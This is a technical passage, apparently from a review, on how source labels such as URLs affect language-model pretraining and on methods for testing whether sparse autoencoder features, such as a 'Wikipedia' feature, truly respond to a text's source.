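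In the version by Gao and colleagues, called MeCo, each document begins with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss covers only the document, so the model learns to use the address but not to predict it. The last 10 percent of training uses plain text without these labels. This "cooldown" is essential for good performance on unlabelled text. A model trained with labels throughout averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without them, well below the 55.7 of a standard model.

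With the cooldown, the average rose to 56.7. Both models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so MeCo used a third less data. The gains in other settings ranged from 0.2 points for a 600-million-parameter model to 1.1 points for a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on C4.

One point is a small difference, and each result comes from a single training run. To estimate the noise, Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of standard training three times with different data, and the averages varied by about 0.1 points. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, although the three runs shared the first nine-tenths of their training, so their averages would be expected to be close. Scores on individual benchmarks moved in both directions, with OpenBookQA (elementary science questions)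 up 5.2 points and Social IQa (everyday social situations) down 1.6.

MeCo did not make the model better at predicting text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.3 on held-out documents, against 13.2 for the standard model. Its higher benchmark scores must therefore come from something that average prediction error does not capture.

At least one developer has trained a large model on text with source labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes adding a label before each training text to give its content type, language, domain and source. At first the developers also trained the model to predict the labels, but later they stopped counting its errors on them. In such a model, a feature for a source name could come from the text that people wrote or from the labels that the developer added.

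### Why random strings work as well as real addresses

One ablation in MeCo is particularly relevant to what source features mean. Gao and colleagues replaced every site name with a random string, so that each page from Wikipedia might begin with something like "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average score was 56.7, the same as with real names.

A random string is useless to the model at first because it contains no information about the site. But the same string comes before every page from that site, so the model can gradually learn what those pages have in common. The label therefore helps training by grouping documents, and the meaning of the name adds no measurable benefit. Allen-Zhu and Li's marker also had no meaning.

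Labels other than website names also work. Those written by a language model after looking at each page, such as "technology leader biography", gave an average of 56.6. Very broad groups helped less. Using only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave an average of 56.2. When only the largest 0.2 percent of sites, which covered 42 percent of the text, kept their names and all other pages were labelled "unknown", the average was 56.4. The names of smaller sites therefore seem to help too, though these last differences are small enough that the experiments need repeating.

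If grouping pages is what matters, a model could learn to represent "pages of this kind" without connecting them to the site's name. A feature that responds to the name may then have little to do with that representation.

Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons why grouping helps. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, as in the junk-data experiments, or it may organise what it learns in a more structured way without learning which groups are better. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

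### Steering a model with an address

The meaning of an address does matter when someone puts it in front of a prompt after training. Made-up addresses such as factquizmaster.com can change the answers only through the words they contain. With a made-up address suited to each benchmark, the MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the standard model's changed by only 0.1 points.

Gao and colleagues also tested the MeCo model with the real addresses of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. They gave the model no worked examples, to maximise the address's influence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

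| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

On CommonsenseQA the two addresses are 7.3 points apart. With about 1,000 questions per benchmark, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so some of the smaller differences could be chance, but the order is the same on all four benchmarks. The model's parameters, and so its stored knowledge, were the same in every row. The address changed the kind of text the model was predicting, and a correct answer is presumably a less likely continuation on 4chan than on a trivia site.

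The earlier finding that "en.wikipedia.org" makes text less toxic, even from a standard model, fits this explanation. Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 passages from each model, with either the address alone as the prompt or no prompt, and scored them with an automatic classifier. The model could write about anything, so the address could have lowered toxicity just by changing the subject. An encyclopaedia article about a river, for example, is unlikely to contain insults. Prompts that begin "According to Wikipedia" also use a source's name to influence the output, but in ordinary words rather than as a URL.

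Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, made the effect stronger. They had trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on documents preceded by their full URLs. When generating text, they ran the model twice at each step, with and without the label, and exaggerated the difference between the two sets of scores:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

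Setting γ = 1 is the same as adding the label, and larger values amplify the label's influence. The researchers mostly used 1.5. They gave the model the opening "Paris is known for" with three different addresses. With the address of Medical Xpress, a medical news site, the model continued with "150 years of medical excellence" and a list of discoveries. With the New York Times address, it produced a numbered list of plain facts about the city. With the Reddit address, it produced chatty text about nightlife and cinema, followed by a claim that a community of actors is called "REDdit".

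The medical version wrongly places the discovery of insulin in Paris instead of Toronto. The medical site's address gave the text a medical subject but did not make it accurate. Labels for topic and format had a more striking effect. With the label for a personal blog about fashion and γ = 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

### Do quality scores and topics help as well?

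If the benefit comes from grouping, other labels should speed up training too. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* compared three kinds of label on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for its educational value. Models trained with URLs reached the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens, but quality scores and labels for topic and format brought no gain. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, found that these other labels do help if they are detailed enough. The table gives average benchmark scores, which are comparable only within a study.

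| Study | Label before the text | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Site name | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| Gao and colleagues | Short topic, freely worded | 55.7 | 56.6 |
| *URLs Help, Topics Guide* | Full URL | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| *URLs Help, Topics Guide* | Quality, three levels | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| *URLs Help, Topics Guide* | Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
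| *Beyond URLs* | Full URL | 46.7 | 47.7 |
| *Beyond URLs* | Quality, two-digit score | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| *Beyond URLs* | Topic and format, freely worded | 46.7 | 47.3 |

Grouping the labels by how specific they are resolves much of the conflict. Gao and colleagues' topics and the successful ones in *Beyond URLs* were short phrases that a language model generated for each page. The topics that failed came from a fixed list of 24 topics and 24 formats.

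However, detail can't be the whole explanation. The successful quality scores run from 25 to 50, which gives at most 26 labels, far fewer than the 576 combinations of topic and format that brought no benefit. Combining labels didn't help either, as a model given both the URL and the coarse quality score averaged 46.1, worse than the standard model. An ideal predictor could ignore a label it didn't need, so the worse result must come from how real models learn.

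*Beyond URLs* also found that putting the same five new tokens before nearly every document raised the average score to 47.1, even though the tokens carried no information about any particular document. This result doesn't fit the idea that labels work by supplying information. The model's attention to the five tokens differed between high- and low-quality documents, so it seems to have used them to keep track of something it inferred from the text. If so, a model can develop its own quality label without the developer providing one.

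*URLs Help, Topics Guide* also tested MeCo and found no gain over standard training, and suggests that differences in data, models and test software may explain this. The gain from URLs appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the averages were nearly the same, at 46.9 and 46.7.

### Which part of the address matters

A full URL has three parts: a prefix ("https://"), a domain ("en.wikipedia.org") and a path ("/wiki/Metadata"). To find out which parts a model uses, *Beyond URLs* first looked at *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model weights and draws on earlier tokens. In 100 sample documents, most of the attention to the URL went to the prefix.

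This is odd, because nearly all addresses begin with "https://", so the prefix carries almost no information about the page. When the researchers trained a model with only the prefix as a label, its average was 46.6, no better than the standard model's 46.7. The path alone gave 46.9, the domain alone 47.2 and the full URL 47.7. So the parts that helped had received little attention. The researchers' explanation is that the prefix acts as an *attention sink*, a token near the start of the text that receives attention the model does not need elsewhere. High attention to a source cue is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on it.

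The domain and the path probably help in different ways. A path often repeats words from the page's title, and a model trained with paths can copy them when it predicts the text. With the path alone, the loss fell almost as fast as with the full URL, but the benchmark score rose much less. Copying makes the training text easier to predict without teaching the model much. A full URL can also hold far more information than a domain, so the 24-bit limit for C4's domains doesn't apply to it.

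The same study used probes to identify a document's topic, quality or author from a model's activations at the document's hundredth token. The author test used 2,157 Guardian articles by 13 writers. Probes did worst on the standard model in all three tasks. Probes on models trained with URLs were among the best at identifying authors and quality, but there was no clear pattern for topics.

This suggests that training with URLs leads a model to represent style and quality more clearly, but part of the improvement may come from these models being somewhat better in general. The probes for topic and quality also scored higher on Qwen2.5, a stronger model of about the same size. Because a probe uses the whole activation vector, its score can't show whether the information is in one feature or in hundreds.

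### When labels make a model worse at recognising sources

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that training a model with source labels made it worse at working out the source of short texts when the label was missing. They generated strings of symbols from artificial grammars, so they knew the source of each string exactly. Each grammar had five levels, with two possible sets of rules at each level, giving 2⁵ = 32 grammars. The labels stated which rules were in use at none, one, three or all five of the levels. Half of the training strings had labels.

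The test was to complete an unlabelled string correctly after seeing its first few symbols. These are the proportions of completed strings that were grammatical:

| Levels labelled in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

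With five symbols, the models with detailed labels failed almost completely. With 25 or more, the fully labelled model did about as well as the unlabelled one, and the partially labelled models did slightly better. Probes likewise identified the grammar hardly better than chance after five symbols from the activations of the models with three or five labelled levels, but by 50 or 100 symbols most of the gap had closed.

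The equation for Wikipedia and Reddit helps explain this. To predict well without a label, a model must have learned what each source is like and infer which source the text comes from. Training with labels makes the first task easier but gives the model less practice at the second. In a long text, the source becomes obvious even without a label, so the model can benefit from what it learned with labels. The average prediction loss did not show these effects, because it was practically the same for all four models when they were tested without labels.

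*URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports a gain with five worked examples and none without, and takes this as confirmation that longer prompts are needed. However, real web pages are less regular than grammars, and nobody has reported a collapse like the one at five symbols in a model trained on ordinary text. The probes in *Beyond URLs* favoured the models with URLs, but they were given a hundred tokens, so their results don't conflict with the grammar study.

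Most of the models whose features appear in the previous section were probably trained without such labels. If the grammar study applies to them, inferring the source from a few tokens would have helped them more than it helps a model trained with labels. A word like "Wikipedia" is one of the quickest ways to identify the source.

There is some evidence that models trained without source labels can still use a label when they get one. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained some models on news articles preceded by their URL, country and continent, and others on the articles alone. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and stated the country and continent in the same label format. They measured how often a model's preferred answer switched correctly between two countries. At three billion parameters, the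 model trained with labels switched correctly for 24.1 percent of the pairs, and the model trained without them did so for 21.4 percent. Most of the switching came from what the models could learn about country names from ordinary news text, where such names are common, and the labels in training added less than three points.

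## How to test what a feature responds to

A feature page shows how a feature behaved on a sample of text that someone else collected. To find out whether the feature responds to a word, a format or a kind of source, a researcher has to choose the text. A sensible order is to look at examples at every activation strength, state a hypothesis, count how often it holds, change the suspected cue while keeping the rest of the text the same, and then intervene in the model.

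### Examples of every strength, from several corpora

A simple way to sample is to divide the range between zero and the feature's highest activation into bands and take the same number of examples from each. The sample should also include some tokens on which the feature is off. If a feature peaks on "Wikipedia" but is weakly active on "wiki", "encyclopedia" and reference lists, the top examples won't show the weaker activations.

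The choice of corpus matters as much as the range. The classic demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, in which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what a song meant. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, such as talks about a football stadium. In those from online novels, characters took things out of briefcases and pockets.

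Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set held top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80 percent of the 25 neurons tested, but also for 82 percent of 33 random directions. They both found one in only 14 percent of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents a specific concept.

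Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets. Sentences from each dataset occupy their own region of BERT's activation space, and a simple linear classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. Nearby sentences within a region also tend to be alike, so the most extreme ones in almost any direction resemble each other. This is a problem for studying source features, because if all the examples come from Wikipedia, a researcher can't tell from them whether a feature responds to "text from Wikipedia", however strongly the model represents it.

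A mixed corpus reduces the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from The Pile and counted how many of the component datasets appeared in each set of top examples. There were always at least two, which is a low bar, but the count takes little effort. Such checks are still needed with sparse autoencoders, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports interpretability scores nearly as high for partly randomised dictionaries (0.87) as for fully trained ones (0.90).

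### Counting the two kinds of error

"Related to Wikipedia" is too vague a hypothesis to fail. "Active on the word 'Wikipedia' and on nothing else" can fail in two ways, and a researcher can count both on fresh text. Suppose that a corpus of a million tokens contains "Wikipedia" 1,000 times, and that the word is a single token. (The numbers are invented.)

| Token | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
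|---|---|---|---|
| "Wikipedia" | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Any other | 100 | 998,900 | 999,000 |

*Recall* is the share of occurrences on which the feature is active, and *precision* is the share of the feature's activations that fall on the word:

recall = 700 ÷ 1,000 = 70%

precision = 700 ÷ (700 + 100) = 87.5%

Feature researchers often use the term *sensitivity* for recall. Accuracy is useless here because a feature that was never active would classify 99.9 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 99.96 percent for this feature.

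Precision also depends on the corpus. If "Wikipedia" occurred only 100 times in the million tokens and the feature behaved as before, the feature would be active on 70 of those occurrences and on about 100 other tokens. Its precision would fall to 41 percent. Precision measured on encyclopaedia text is therefore a poor estimate of precision on forum posts.

Sampling by bands also requires weighting each band by its size. Suppose that 200 of the 800 activations are strong and all fall on "Wikipedia", while 500 of the 600 weak ones fall on it. Equal samples from the two groups would give an estimated precision of about 92 percent, but weighting the groups by size gives the correct figure of 87.5 percent.

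Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, explain how to interpret the balance between precision and recall for probes that use a few neurons, and the same reasoning applies to features. High recall with low precision suggests that the hypothesis is too narrow, or that the feature mixes unrelated things. For example, a feature thought to respond to "Wikipedia" might respond to any online reference work, including "Britannica". High precision with low recall suggests that the hypothesis is too broad, as when the feature responds to "Wikipedia" only in citations.

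It helps to read the errors one by one. If most of the 300 misses are in web addresses, another feature may be active there instead. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. The sparsity penalty favours using one specific feature over using a general and a specific one together, so the general feature stays off where one would expect it to be active.

The negative examples need as much care as the positive ones. Gurnee and colleagues point out that comparing politicians with other people can't distinguish a feature for politicians from one for politics in general, and comparing politicians with random words can't distinguish it from one for people. A test for a "Wikipedia" feature likewise needs negative examples that include other encyclopaedias, other websites and other words beginning with "Wiki", as well as random text.

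### Swapping the cue

The word "Wikipedia" and encyclopaedic prose often occur together, so a feature that responds to one can also have good precision and recall for the other. A researcher can find out which one activates the feature by testing it on four sets of passages: encyclopaedia text with and without the word, and other text with and without it. The table shows the main patterns of activation and their most likely meanings.

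| Encyclopaedia, with word | Encyclopaedia, without | Other text, with word | Other text, without | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Off | Active | Off | The word |
| Active | Active | Off | Off | The kind of source, or something that goes with it |
| Active | Off | Off | Off | The word in an encyclopaedic setting, such as a page header |
| Active | Active | Active | Off | Either cue is enough |
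| Active | Active | Active | Active | Something broader than both |
| Off | Off | Off | Off | The hypothesis is wrong, or the passages lack some necessary context |

The fourth pattern, a response to either the name "Wikipedia" or a few sentences of typical Wikipedia prose, could mean that the model recognises the source from whatever evidence it has. But a feature that combines two unrelated patterns would give the same result, so further tests are needed to distinguish the two explanations.

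Real results will be less clear-cut. Suppose the feature is active in 90 percent of encyclopaedia passages with the word and 10 percent without it, and in 80 percent of other passages with the word and 5 percent without it. Adding the word raises the rate by 80 percentage points in encyclopaedia text and 75 in other text, an average of 77.5. Moving from other text to encyclopaedia text raises it by only 10 points with the word and 5 without, an average of 7.5, so this is essentially a word feature.

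The test works only if little else changes. The researcher should replace "Wikipedia" with another name, such as "Britannica", because deleting it may leave a broken sentence. Both kinds of text should cover the same topics, or a feature for rivers may look like a feature for encyclopaedias. A model of this kind processes text from left to right, so a word can't affect activations before it. The swap should therefore come early in the passage, and the researcher should record activations on both the name and the ordinary words that follow.

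The nearest published equivalent is *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which examined features that are more active on worked-out solutions than on ordinary text. These features might represent reasoning, or only words like "wait" and "therefore". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features became significantly more active.

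That range includes small effects, and the researchers classified each feature by the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, inserting tokens had a large effect on 23 to 66 percent of features. Those shares are still high enough that contrasting two kinds of text is an unreliable way to find features that respond to more than particular words.

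The language model Gemini 3 Pro tried to write two kinds of counterexample for 248 of the surviving features: text without reasoning that raised the feature above half its previous maximum, and paraphrases of reasoning that left it below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 features passed. The test is strict, because the search could stop after three counterexamples of each kind. The invented Wikipedia feature, with its 300 misses and 100 false alarms, would probably fail too. Searching for counterexamples is a good way to find what else activates a feature, but measuring how often that happens requires counts on representative text.

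### Ablation and steering

A feature may track a source perfectly and still have no effect on what the model writes. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera calls current validation "largely correlational and ad hoc" and proposes a statistical test based on paired ablations. The test lets researchers stop collecting data at any point and limits the share of false discoveries across a whole dictionary.

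To test a Wikipedia feature, a researcher would ablate it in passages where "/wiki" comes next, measure how much the loss rises, and then do the same in unrelated text. If the feature responds to the word "Wikipedia", ablating it should raise the loss mainly just after that word. If it responds to the kind of source, ablating it should affect many predictions throughout an encyclopaedia article, even one that never names its source.

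Removing anything from a model's activations may change its output, so ablation needs a comparison. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, ablated 100 features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose features whose weights pointed to a coherent group of output tokens, and paired each with another feature of matching size that was active at the same position. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, ablating the chosen feature changed the score of its top token more than ablating its partner did. The median changes were between 0.8 and 7.1 for the chosen features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for their partners.

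This result is partly arithmetic, because removing a direction that raises a token's score will lower that score unless later layers compensate. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows that later layers usually don't compensate fully.

Steering is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with each of three supposed reasoning features, adding twice the feature's highest observed activation. On GPQA, a test of difficult four-option science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 or 33.3 percent, depending on the feature. Two of these scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the steering probably disrupted the model's answers in general. Strengths within the feature's normal range are safer. Even then, if steering makes the model write "Wikipedia" more often, a feature for the word alone would have the same effect. A shift towards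 encyclopaedic prose that doesn't mention the name would be better evidence for a source feature.

### Why labels mislead

Automatic labels are usually based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly, so they don't account for weak activations or for passages where the feature might have been active but wasn't. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes ways to write labels that hold for a broader set of activating contexts. It also scores descriptions of the effects of intervening on a feature. This method can explain features that the usual scores miss.

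The usual scores for a feature's label measure how well another language model can predict the feature's activations from that label. According to EleutherAI, a research group that develops open labelling tools, these scores are biased towards recall, and random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. For the label "Wikipedia", almost any random sentence is easy to rule out. Having a language model write the test sentences creates other gaps. Given the label "stop", it might write only sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop".

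In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) also find that feature labels tend to be too broad. They test each label against sentences that closely resemble those that activate the feature, then revise the label step by step. For a label like "references to Wikipedia", a suitable test sentence would cite another encyclopaedia in the same way.

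Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that a low score can result from a problem with either the label or the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid this ambiguity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by not using a label. They gave 15 short passages that activated a feature to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

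They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (6 percent) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 (2 percent) that were active on a fifth or fewer. These failures seem to be real, because human judges rated 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its true examples, compared with 83 percent of actual examples. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 for a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for 65,000.

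These averages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are. Tian and colleagues kept only features that occurred at least 15 times in two million tokens and usually stayed active when the passage was cut to ten tokens on either side. In the million-feature dictionary, 79 percent of features did not meet these conditions. A feature that needs several sentences of context to detect encyclopaedic text would probably have been excluded.

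A feature for a broad concept may be inactive on much of the text about that concept. In July 2024, Turner, Jermyn and Batson described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread a test of three well-known Claude 3 Sonnet features, for brain science, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions. A later Claude model rated 160,000 snippets for their relevance to these subjects. The features were inactive in most snippets on their own subject. The brain-science feature, for example, did not respond to a passage about the growth of nerve fibres after injury. Other features were active in many of these snippets, and one was active in every snippet with a top rating for tourist attractions. So if a "Wikipedia" feature is inactive on a Wikipedia article, the model may still represent the source through other features.

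*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether labels hold when the meaning stays the same but the wording, language or script changes. The study used 300 sentences and their professional translations, with paraphrases that native speakers checked. Serbian was useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without loss. Karne selected features in Gemma 3 27B whose labels described content and that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which such a feature was inactive on another version of the sentence.

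| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original translation | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. But the selection favours English and Russian, since every feature had to be active in those languages to qualify. Karne also looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence counted as a miss. These problems don't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts in the same way, because the words and their order are identical. In that comparison, the Cyrillic version had 1.35 times as many misses as the Latin version at layer 53.

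Karne connects this ordering to the training data. English is the main language of 40 to 45 percent of pages in recent Common Crawl snapshots, Russian of 6 to 7 percent, and Serbian of less than 0.3 percent. People also write Serbian more often in the Latin script than in Cyrillic. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by varying the training data. Before describing a Wikipedia feature as a feature for the site rather than for its English name, researchers should include "Википедија" and other spellings in the recall test.

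### Weights, generated text and probes

Some methods need no sample of text. Liu and Deng compare the direction that activates a feature with the vectors through which the model reads its input tokens. For the output, they use essentially the same calculation as Neuronpedia's lists of raised tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the input comparison gives coherent tokens for many features in the early layers but for hardly any after the first third of the model. The share of features for which the output calculation gives coherent tokens starts near zero and passes 50 percent at the last layer. The Wikipedia feature is at layer 18 of 32, so only the output calculation is likely to be informative for it.

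In the two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features passed the test for coherent output tokens. That share depends heavily on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer in each model. Lists of spelling variants, such as "http" and "HTTP", also score well on their test. A list like "/wiki", " entry" and " Commons" might well fail it, although a person can see the connection. Reading the weights is a quick way to find word features, but it can't show that a feature recognises a style of writing spread over a paragraph.

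Another approach is to have a language model write text that activates the feature. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a copy of the open model Qwen3.6-27B to do this. Its input is a direction v, and its reward for a text x is

s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

Here hₜ(x) is the original model's activation vector at token *t*, and the cosine measures how closely it points in the direction v. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to describe a feature in words directly from its direction. This is convenient, but the description needs the same tests as any other label.

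With eight attempts per feature, the generator activated 89 percent of 512 features not seen in training. For about 30 percent, it exceeded the highest activation found in ten million tokens of web text, so it could find triggers that a corpus lacks. But labels based on its texts were too narrow. They matched only 38 percent of the passages that activated the feature, compared with 71 percent for labels based on web text. The generator also failed on 29 percent of features for lists and tables, but on only 0.1 percent of features for topics. This weakness matters here because many source cues involve layout.

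A supervised probe is a better starting point than these methods for testing whether a model represents a particular source, because it starts with the source. The other methods all start with a direction that someone has already chosen, and the dictionary may have no single feature for the source. Gurnee and colleagues used probes restricted to a small number of neurons to look for properties including the origin of documents in The Pile. The restriction helps to locate the information, but a probe that tests whether the information is there at all should have access to the whole activation vector.

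Using features as the probe's input brings little benefit. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of five standard kinds of probe, then picked again with probes on SAE features added to the options, and compared the two picks on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked SAE probes on 14 tasks, but adding the option slightly lowered the average test score. It also brought no meaningful gain when data was scarce or unbalanced, and SAE probes did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some of the training labels were wrong.

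The most relevant comparison for source recognition used test data that differed from the training data, for example in language. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the eight tasks in this comparison. One SAE probe, meant to detect the phrase "living room", used eight features, one of which responded to materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the probe's results on the altered text. A readable label made the irrelevant feature easy to spot, but it didn't make the original probe more reliable.

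Ordinary probes can also learn to detect something other than a text's source. The classifier that separated Wikipedia from Quora in BERT's activations may have relied mostly on the difference between statements and questions. To test fairly for Wikipedia, a researcher should train the probe on articles and other texts about the same subjects, with site names, addresses and boilerplate removed, and test it on new topics. The researcher should also train a classifier on simple word counts. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may be relying on the passage's vocabulary. If the probe does clearly better and no single feature passes the cue-swap test, the model probably represents the source through a combination of features.

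## Whether a feature reflects the model, the dictionary or the data

Even a feature that passes these tests depends partly on choices made by people who did not train the model. They chose the text used to train the sparse autoencoder and the text used for the feature's page, and either choice can produce what looks like a fact about the model.

### Three datasets behind one feature

The pretraining corpus shapes the model's weights, and so determines what information its activations contain. The autoencoder's training text determines which of that information gets a feature of its own. The text on the feature page supplies the examples, the density and, indirectly, the label. The three may be the same or different:

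| Model | Pretraining corpus | Autoencoder's training text | Text for examining features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta's unpublished mix | SlimPajama | SlimPajama |
| GPT-2 small | WebText | OpenWebText | OpenWebText |
| Pythia 160M | The Pile | The Pile | The Pile |

He and colleagues took the text for their Llama autoencoder from SlimPajama, sampling its subsets, which include web pages, code, books and scientific papers, in their original proportions. They cut each document off after 1,024 tokens, so a footer at the end of a long page never reached the autoencoder. The resulting Wikipedia feature is weak evidence of what Meta's training corpus contains, because Llama could have learned to recognise the word from many different mixtures of text.

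A feature's density depends on the third dataset. Suppose a feature is active on every occurrence of "Wikipedia" and nowhere else. In a corpus with 80 occurrences per million tokens, its density is 0.008 percent. In a corpus with 400, its density is 0.04 percent, although the model and the dictionary are the same.

A feature's label can also vary with the model that writes it. Neuronpedia gives two labels, from different labelling models, for feature 18245 at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. One is "web URLs", while the other adds "particularly those related to Wikipedia". The tokens the feature promotes, which include a Hebrew letter and symbols such as "®" and "½", have no obvious link to Wikipedia. The second label may only reflect that many of the links in the examples happened to lead to Wikipedia.

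In the Pythia row, all three datasets match. Paulo and Belrose (2025) used The Pile throughout in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which studied Pythia, a small open model from EleutherAI. A match may make features more reliable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cho and colleagues, who argue that outside text is partly unfamiliar to a model, and who got more reproducible features by training autoencoders on text that the model itself had generated.

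### GPT-2 and the missing Wikipedia pages

Researchers can check a source feature in GPT-2 against a known gap in the model's training corpus, WebText. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe building WebText from pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping links with at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. After cleaning, the corpus held slightly over eight million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. They removed all Wikipedia documents because many test datasets draw on Wikipedia and the overlap could have complicated their evaluation.

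GPT-2 small nevertheless has clear Wikipedia features at several layers, because other websites mention Wikipedia, link to it and copy its articles.

Radford and colleagues' overlap check gives some idea of the copying. They measured the share of eight-word sequences in several test sets that also occur in WebText. The share was 1.6 percent for WikiText-2, 2.4 percent for WikiText-103 and 6.3 percent for enwik8, which all consist of Wikipedia text, and 0.9 percent for Penn Treebank, a set of old newspaper articles. Across the test sets, many matches were common phrases, but many were longer and came from duplicated text. The figures can't show in which direction the text was copied, since Wikipedia also quotes other sites.

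GPT-2 could also predict Wikipedia's prose without training on Wikipedia's own pages. On WikiText-2, GPT-2 small had a perplexity of 29.4, better than the 39.1 of the best earlier model. On WikiText-103 it was well behind, at 37.5 against 18.3, but the largest GPT-2 model beat the earlier best on both. OpenAI's *Better language models* notes that GPT-2 outperformed models trained specifically on Wikipedia without training on that data.

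GPT-2's layer 2 feature raises " encyclopedia", " Wikimedia" and " Commons" as well as Wikipedia's name. GPT-2 must have learned those connections from its training text, so WebText evidently contains pages that discuss Wikipedia or use its vocabulary. The features can't show whether WebText includes Wikipedia's own pages, let alone which articles or how many, because GPT-2 has these features even though OpenAI removed those pages.

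OpenAI published only a sample of WebText, so Bloom trained the GPT-2 dictionaries on OpenWebText, an outside re-creation. *OpenGPT-2* describes how its makers removed near-duplicates and documents of fewer than 128 tokens. The two corpora may not contain the same pages, so some of the activations used to train the dictionaries may be GPT-2's responses to websites it never saw in training.

### Features in untrained models

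A recognisable "Wikipedia" feature could appear even in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several untrained versions of each. One version had the weights from before the first training step, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

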